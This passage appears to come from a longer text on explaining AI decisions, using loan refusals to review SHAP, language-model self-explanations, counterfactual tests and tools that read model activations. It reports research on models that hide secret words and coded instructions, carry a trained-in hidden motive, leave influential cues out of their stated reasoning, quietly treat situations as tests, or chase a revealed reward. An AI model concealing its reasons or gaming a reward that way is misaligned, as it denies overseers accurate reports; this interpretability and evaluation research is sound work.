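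A readable formula can also be hard to explain. Few applicants or loan officers could follow one with 44 terms, and a lender would still have to reduce it to about four reasons, which requires a reference group, just as it does for the three-input formula. Pairs of SHAP tools agreed on only 2.4 of the four reasons on average for the logistic regression, even though anyone with access could inspect every coefficient. If the formula contains near-duplicates such as debt and repayments, the weight on each may be an accident of training.

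Some lenders can't freely choose their model either, because they buy a score from an outside company. A lender might use the formula "0.01 × credit score − 0.8 × missed payments" and call it readable. But if the credit score comes from an opaque model, the applicant learns that the score was too low and not why. Someone still has to run an explanation module on the model that produced the score.

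## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

If the lender's model is a language model, the applicant or the loan officer can type "why?" and read an answer within seconds.

A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one, from all the text before it, then adding that piece and predicting again. Suppose the text contains the lender's instructions and the application, and the model continues it with "refused". When somebody asks why, the model receives the same text plus the refusal and the question, and continues in the same way. Training has made it good at writing the kind of reasons that usually follow a loan refusal, but those reasons don't have to match the computation that produced "refused". This is how the reply in the first section could give the debt relative to the income as the reason, although the formula contains no such ratio.

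### Sarkar's argument, and a reply

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's account of its own answer is not really an explanation. LIME and SHAP can be inaccurate, but they get their numbers from the model they describe, whereas a self-explanation comes from running the language model again. An accurate account of how the model reached its first answer would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the *activations*, the lists of numbers a neural network computes between input and output. If the model has no access to any of these when it writes the account, the account can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the reasons still aren't based on any of these sources. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are meant to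 explain.

People may wrongly treat the second answer as a check on the first. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer that it was, and that it appeared in the standard legal databases. Sarkar proposes that a system respond to "why?" by first stating that it cannot explain its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, which might still help a loan officer think through an application.

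Sarkar's conclusion depends on the "if". When a language model continues a conversation, it reuses intermediate results from the earlier text, so it may have access to some of the information, but researchers dispute whether models use it. People can test what an explanation implies without settling that dispute. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment can check, rather than as a description of the computation.

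In one of their cases, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It usually claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, and in only 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b". Another AI system had proposed this explanation, but the same test works when a model explains its own answer. Sarkar gives a good reason not to believe such explanations automatically, but how often they are wrong has to be measured.

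### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarkar's objection is weaker here because this reasoning can shape the answer, but a model can still leave out whatever decided the case. It might discuss an applicant's debt and income, then refuse the loan because of their address. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues planted cues that push a model towards a particular answer, and found that its reasoning didn't always mention the cues that influenced it. A loan officer who can read the model's reasoning therefore has more information, but still can't assume that the reasoning is complete.

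### Asking for the smallest change that would flip the answer

Self-explanations are easiest to test when they take the form of a counterfactual, because a counterfactual makes an exact prediction. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a case and record its answer.
2. Ask it to change the case as little as possible so that its answer would have been the opposite.
3. Give it the changed case in a fresh conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer.
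4. If the answer flips, the counterfactual is valid. Its *excess distance* is how much further it lies from the original case than the nearest case that would also have flipped the answer.

Suppose a language model applies the loan formula correctly. Income can range from 0 to 100 thousand, debt from 0 to 40 thousand and missed payments from 0 to 4, all in whole numbers. Distance is the change in each input divided by that input's full range, averaged over the three inputs. The nearest approved application has an income of 42 thousand, at a distance of (12 ÷ 100) ÷ 3 = 0.04.

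| The model's proposed change | Score | Valid? | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 38 | −0.2 | No | 0.027 | Not counted |
| Income 42 | 0 | Yes | 0.040 | 0 |
| Income 90, no debt, no missed payments | 4.4 | Yes | 0.383 | 0.343 |

An applicant who followed the first reply would aim for the suggested income and be refused again. The third is true but useless, since everyone knows that lenders approve rich people without debts.

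In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven language models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had to judge whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease.

To find the nearest flip exactly, the researchers had each model judge every possible case. The income task uses only age (17 to 96) and 24 levels of education, so there are 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible people. The other two tasks use four inputs each and have 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients. The researchers could then look up what the model would answer for any change it proposed. They compared each explanation only with the model's own answers, so it didn't matter whether the model was right about real incomes or house prices.

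They used two prompts. One simply asked for a revision that would flip the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision, just beyond the model's own decision boundary, and explained how to measure distance. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Prompt | Valid | Excess distance when valid | Exact nearest change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
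| Income | Smallest change | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 95.6% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Across all three tasks, the models found the exact nearest change in about 3 per cent of cases with the first prompt and 15 per cent with the second.

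With the first prompt, the models made much larger changes than necessary. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house possible in 46 per cent of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. With the second prompt, the models changed too little, and most of their changes left the answer the same. The few that did alter the answer were close to minimal, probably because the original case was already near the boundary.

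No model did well on both measures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on the income task with the second prompt, at 67 per cent, but only 18 per cent on house prices. o3 scored 50, 40 and 32 per cent on the three tasks. The researchers found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The trade-off persisted for Llama 3.3 70B when they changed the distance measure or tried twenty wordings of each prompt.

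### Why the models missed their own boundaries

Mayne and colleagues checked three possible causes. One was that the model gives inconsistent answers to the same case, which would prevent any counterfactual from being reliably valid. To test this, they asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording.

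Difficulty measuring distance may also have held back the models not trained to reason at length. Asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, they chose correctly 58 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The three reasoning models scored between 98 and 100 per cent on this question but still failed the main test.

The third possibility is that the models can't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts on house prices. The model compared candidate houses and calculated distances correctly, but it wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model it couldn't access, and it never tried to predict its own answer. The researchers then prompted it to propose at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each. It followed the instructions, but validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per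 cent, and its valid changes overshot slightly more.

Mayne and colleagues think training may be responsible. Models learn about the outside world from text, and the usual later training doesn't reward them for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation. It isn't yet known whether they could learn to do this. The tasks were unrealistically simple, with two to four inputs, and the researchers expect tasks with more inputs to be harder.

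A lender can at least carry out the third step itself. Testing the proposed change once is enough to catch an income of 38 before the applicant sees it. If the change fails, a program could request another and keep testing, but that would be the counterfactual search described in an earlier section, with a language model supplying the guesses.

### Larger models, and a prompt that improves appearances

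On ordinary text, larger models do much better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. It then edited the text as little as possible to flip its answer, and answered again for the edited version.

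The share of edits that flipped the answer rose by about 12 percentage points each time model size doubled. On the film reviews, averaged over three prompts, it was 4 per cent for the smallest Llama and 89 per cent for the largest. But most of the gain came among the smaller models. With the plain prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama flipped its answer on 80 per cent of reviews and the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 82 per cent. Qwen's share rose from 92 to 94 per cent between its two largest sizes. The 12-point figure is therefore weak evidence of how even larger models would do.

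These success rates look far better than those of Mayne and colleagues in 2025, although both groups asked for minimal changes. The main reason is probably that the two groups measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text survived. By that measure, changing "dull" to "engaging" in a review is a small edit, but it may move the review far past the point where the answer flips. Nobody can list every possible review to find the nearest one that would flip the answer, and Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that the edits achieved this.

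They also tested whether the edits looked sensible to people by calculating what share of each model's changes fell on words that human annotators had marked as supporting the correct label. In one prompt, they told the model to list the words that had caused its answer, then change only those. This prompt gave the best match with the human markings in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and it also kept the text closest to the original in 15.

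Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes explanations look better while making them less faithful. Their figures only partly support this. The prompt produced fewer flips than the plain prompt in 9 of the 20 combinations and more in 11. It produced fewer flips in 13 combinations when compared with another prompt, which kept the original question and answer in the same conversation.

The three largest Qwen models all flipped less often than with the plain prompt on both tasks. The largest flipped 83 per cent of film reviews, down from 94 per cent, but 60 per cent of its changes fell on marked words, up from 54 per cent. Someone comparing the two sets of edits by eye might well have preferred the set that flipped fewer reviews.

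### Planting an influence and asking about it

Most people who ask a language model why it gave an answer get an explanation in ordinary sentences instead of a counterfactual. Researchers can test whether such explanations are faithful by adding an influence they control to the input. For example, a lender could add the line "a senior colleague expects us to refuse this one" to some applications. If the model refuses an application with the line and approves the same application without it, a faithful explanation of the refusal should mention the line.

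Karvonen and colleagues did this with two kinds of cue. The first was a user's opinion, added to a post from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The second was a cue in a multiple-choice exam question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. They ran each question ten times with the cue and ten times without. For each model and kind of cue, they collected 150 cases in which the cue made the answer it favoured at least 50 percentage points more common, and 150 in which it made a difference of at most 15 points. Then they asked the model why it had given its answer.

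They put the same question to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcripts. The table shows how often each explanation named the cue.

| Explanation | Opinion, when it mattered | Opinion, when it did not | Exam cue, when it mattered | Exam cue, when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
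| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

The two Qwen models' explanations almost never mentioned the user's opinion, even when it had decided the answer. The larger model's explanations mentioned the exam cues more often, but still left out most of the cues that had affected its answers. Claude Opus 4.8's explanations cited the opinion every time, including when it had made no difference.

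The researchers also asked the Qwen models directly whether removing the cue would change their answer. Qwen3-8B replied yes in at least 99 per cent of cases, whether or not it was true. So the model that hardly ever gave the opinion as a reason agreed almost every time that its answer depended on it. The larger model nearly always replied no. A loan officer who got such a reply would learn more about how the question was worded than about the decision. (Training on many tested examples made both models' yes-or-no answers more accurate.)

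A US lender using such a model would have trouble complying with Regulation B, because these explanations usually left out a factor that had decided the answer.

Planted cues work as a test only on models they can sway. Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue that models are becoming harder to sway as they improve, which leaves fewer cases to test. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. A planted cue is also a single, conspicuous influence, unlike the many ordinary ones in a real application. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted cues but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

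### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Explanations can also be tested without tricking the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help people predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer to a case from the case and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its answer and explanation, then predict the answer to an altered case. The studies below use the second version and compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

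In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

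The volunteers therefore became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing each question a second time. The study is also too small to measure a two-point gain reliably, so the claim that explanations consistently help people is stronger than the evidence supports.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a rule that also applied to the second question, and misled them when a detail sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly predicted from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

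Hong and Roth ran the same test with two language models in place of people. The weaker one gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15. The models could decline to predict, so part of this gain probably comes from their guessing more often. The gain was similar whether the explained model had written its reasons before or after its answer. For the weaker predictor, it was 30.2 points when the reasons came first and 31.5 when they came after.

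Language models are poor substitutes for people in this test. A language model's predictions agreed with the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time on the questions both answered, and guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50. This matters because the largest study used only language models as predictors.

That study, by Mayne and colleagues in 2026, gives the best evidence that self-explanations are useful. They turned records about patients, employees and bank customers, among others, into yes-or-no questions and put them to 18 models. Each altered case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the answers. To allow for how easy the predictions already were, the researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

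(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, they have gained 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25 per cent. The explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent on this measure, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gains ranged by topic from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

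Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers swapped in an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the predictors gained nearly as much. For the Claude models, the gain fell from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent. An outsider with no access to the model could therefore have told the predictors most of what they learned.

Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so both choices killed the men even though its stated principle did not depend on sex. In the income task, explanations misled most often when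 education or occupation changed, and changes in race or sex made no difference to how often they misled. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the important inputs, and are not hiding a bias.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit. They collected unexpected behaviour and mistakes, like the one about randomNum, from real conversations with users, and asked the models to explain them. Five predictors, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B than with the conversation alone.

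Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A diagnosis based on nine listed facts has a limited number of possible reasons, which an explanation can narrow down. A strange mistake in a long conversation could come from almost anything in it, and the model's explanation may be no better than anyone else's guess. A loan decision is more like the diagnosis, so a self-explanation would probably be of some help in predicting it. But applicants most want a reason when a refusal seems odd, and an odd refusal may be more like the strange mistake.

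The newest closed models these studies tested are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their makers have since released successors. It would be risky to assume that the successors explain themselves better. In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger closed models to give more helpful explanations, and letting models reason for longer did little to improve the explanations.

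## Modules that put a language model's internal states into words

When a language model refuses a loan application and then explains why, the explanation is new text that may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. While reading the application, the model computes an activation at every layer for each word or part of a word. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each activation is a list of about 4,000 numbers. Researchers have trained explanation modules that take these activations as input and describe them in sentences, so that people don't have to rely on the model's own account.

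Such a module needs access to the model's internal states. A lender could use one if it runs an open model on its own computers. If it sends applications to another company's model instead, it gets only text back, so that company would have to run the module.

### Answering questions about activations

Nobody can look at an internal state made of 4,000 numbers and write down what it means, so examples for training a module to do this are hard to find. LatentQA, a method from 2024, creates them by giving a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate in a conversation with a user. The researchers save the model's activations from the conversation and train a second model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instruction to determine the right answers.

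*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two more training tasks. In the first, the module answers yes-or-no questions made from seven collections of labelled text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the second, it predicts up to 20 words or word parts that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The second task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

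The question to the module contains placeholders. After the module's second layer, a program scales each saved activation to the size of the module's own activation at a placeholder and adds the two. The later layers process the sum along with the words of the question.

The researchers tested these oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave users hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle was right 59 per cent of the time, against 52. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a sentence like "The secret is", a method that doesn't look inside the model.

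The secret words were not in the text, so the oracle could not have copied them. In most uses the text does contain the answer, which makes a correct response harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the reconstruction. Suppose an oracle reads the activations of a lender's model and correctly answers that the applicant has missed a payment. The loan officer could have read that in the application, and the answer doesn't show whether the missed payment affected the decision.

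### Learning from experiments on the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained modules on answers that came from analysing the model or experimenting on it. They used three kinds of question:

- **What does a feature respond to?** A feature is a direction in the space of activations. If activations point strongly in that direction at the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
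- **What happens if an activation is replaced?** While the model reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The module must predict whether the output changes, and to what.
- **What happens if part of the input is removed?** The researchers delete a hint from a multiple-choice question, for example, and run the model again.

The question about removing input is the most useful one for a loan decision. A lender can ask whether the model would still have refused without the line about the missed payment, and can get a definite answer by deleting the line and running the model again.

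A module made from the model itself and trained on tens of thousands of examples scored 76 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The same model scored 40 without training, and a program that copied the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. But when a program used the reference descriptions to predict where each feature would be active, the correlation with the real activity was only 0.43, so even a module that reproduced those descriptions perfectly would describe the model rather loosely.

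### Rebuilding the activation from the text

For most activations, researchers have no reference description at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, avoid needing one. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then restores it. Theirs uses ordinary English as the compressed form, and it works in four steps:

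1. A program takes an activation from one layer of the model, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives this activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description.
3. The *reconstructor*, another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a new activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to get closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this easier.

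If both modules start as plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. During later training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from what it learned at this stage. Descriptions can get a good reconstruction score without being readable or true.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss

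L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. Always answering with the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An invented example has only two activations of two numbers each. Both have length 1, as Anthropic's do after scaling, and their average is (0.5, 0.5).

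| Original h | Rebuilt ĥ | ‖h − ĥ‖² | ‖h − h̄‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.5 = 0.52. Anthropic's autoencoders typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make every sentence true

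Suppose the activation (1, 0) comes from a plumber's loan application with a missed payment, and the verbalizer writes "loan application from a nurse with a missed payment". If the reconstructor has learned to respond to "missed payment" and ignore occupations, it produces (0.96, 0.28) whether or not the text mentions a nurse. The false detail doesn't increase the reconstruction error, so training doesn't discourage it.

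A false detail can even improve the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims that were related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. For example, "nurse" might help the reconstructor, even if it is false, by suggesting someone with a steady job.

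Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found another gap in the scoring. Suppose an activation points right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1), each equally often. The description "it is horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to (0, 0), which has no direction, so the reconstructor's expected loss is 2, the same as with no description. Guessing "left" or "right" at random also gives an average loss of 2, because the loss is 0 when the guess is correct and 4 when it is wrong. The score therefore doesn't favour a cautious true statement over a confident guess.

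### What Anthropic found with its own models

Some of Anthropic's best evidence comes from editing the description and observing how the model responds. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that the second line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed the related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time.

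The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In a harder test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools.

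Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test without saying so in its output. It found them in 16 per cent of runs in a destructive coding test and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on its website. These percentages are useful mainly for comparison, because they depend on how many activations were sampled. The researchers counted a run if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen activations mentioned testing, so a larger sample could have raised the figures.

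One advantage of an autoencoder over an oracle is that it doesn't need a question, which can suggest its own answer. In the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

Anthropic states two main limits. The descriptions contain invented details, and the method takes a lot of computation because the module writes hundreds of words or word parts for every activation it reads. Running it over a whole loan conversation would be impractical.

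### How much of the text is invented

Lek and colleagues measured the invented details in descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that the activation came from. In another test, a language model answered questions about that text, such as its topic or tense, using only the description.

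| Autoencoder for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The descriptions were useful even though most of their claims had no support in the text, because they tend to get the general subject right and the particulars wrong. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text ended by giving someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names.

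The judge compared claims only with the source text, so a claim it counted as unsupported could still be right about the model. The judge was also a language model, and it can make mistakes.

Lek and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's training method on three open models and found that invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of invented claims in Claude models was high but stayed roughly constant. The two teams used different models and judges, so it's unclear which result is more typical, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

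Lek and colleagues also tried a different training score, which rewards descriptions that narrow down the possible activations, as "it is horizontal" does. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84 to 72 per cent on the first model, from 78 to 61 on the second and from 81 to 73 on the third, and the descriptions remained almost as useful.

### When longer training hurts

Invented details would matter less if the descriptions reliably revealed what an investigator wants to know. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests for this on the open model Qwen3-8B. (Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper.)

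In one test, the model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then a 31st with a wrong option marked. Sometimes it chooses the wrong option only because of the mark, and sometimes it would have given the same wrong answer anyway. A judge has to tell these cases apart from the description. Similarly, a refused loan applicant wants to know whether a particular line in the application made the difference.

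In another test, the autoencoder read activations from essays, blog posts and old books. Qwen3-8B then had to guess the writer's native language, the writer's age group or the period of the book. Under almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from the descriptions than from the text itself. This matters to lenders because it suggests that a model's activations can contain an applicant's likely age or native language even when the model can't or won't state it. The descriptions looked less useful when compared with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

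Every score rose sharply during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words, but got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. The reconstruction score improved throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose details useful to an investigator as they gain details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

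After the first 100 rounds, neither longer training nor any of the researchers' changes to the method improved results on the test with the misleading mark. The researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. *Would this change your answer?* had already found that autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the conversation alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to get counterfactual explanations from activations.

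Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by training finished autoencoders for 50 more rounds, using a language model to reward accurate claims and penalize false ones. When they applied the same reward from the start, the descriptions became vague instead. One described a text only as an academic event "or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

### Identifying a state without explaining it

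An accurate description may still not be an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a clerk can use an application number to retrieve the whole file, but the number doesn't contain the reason the application was refused.

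Some researchers prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation itself. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced its answer, Austin, to an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it.

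Anthropic's experiments with edited descriptions look similar. Šekrst and Geld accept that they show a causal link but dispute the researchers' interpretation of it. In one experiment, Claude was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the adjustment may work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would give the same result whether the state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

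Their objection is strongest against someone who treats a single description as the model's reason, and weaker against Anthropic's case studies, which the researchers backed up with other methods. Good evidence also suggests that the descriptions follow the content of the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic with activations, such as "France" minus "Paris" plus "Rome". At the best position in the text, the descriptions named the expected word, here "Italy", 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer is therefore unlikely to be just writing plausible prose, though the result doesn't show how a model uses the activation in a decision.

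### Whether a model has better access to itself

These modules usually start as copies of the model they describe. Li and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their *privileged access hypothesis* is that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can learn to explain them. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how well the models' descriptions matched reference descriptions and, for whole activations, the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

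| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to convert the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that step | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

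The model explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama did, and Li and colleagues report the same pattern for questions about replaced activations and removed input. But its two close relatives explained it about as well. The larger Llama also gained ten points on features when the researchers first taught it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having activations in a similar format rather than from being the same model.

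Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of claims that models can report on their own internal states. They argue that a test of privileged access to those states must be impossible to pass from the input alone, and that some well-known tests can be passed that way. In one, earlier researchers sorted sentences about everyday behaviour into two groups according to the model's activations. The model learned from examples to predict the groups, which seemed to show that it could inspect its activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the representations of the words from before the model processed them. When they changed the groups so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common group.

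They also re-examined a finding that Claude models can sometimes detect when researchers have altered their activations. They tested four open models on a third kind of case, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers left its activations unaltered. The models often reported an alteration anyway. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to tell what caused it.

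These results don't refute Li and colleagues, because Singh and colleagues mainly studied models without special training and did not test the trained modules in these experiments. When a module describes a feature, it receives only the feature and its layer, so it can't guess from a passage of text. The objection applies more strongly to questions about removed input, since an outsider who reads the text might also guess that deleting a hint would change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still lists privileged access as a hypothesis.

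### Checking a description before relying on it

Suppose a lender uses an autoencoder to describe its language model's internal state just before the model writes "refused", and the description mentions that the applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood. The application gives an address but no information about the area.

The loan officer should first check any factual claims against the application, then read the descriptions of neighbouring activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across several positions were more likely to be true, and that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. They could test this only for claims about the input text. A mistaken claim about the model's reasoning might also recur, because the same verbalizer writes every description.

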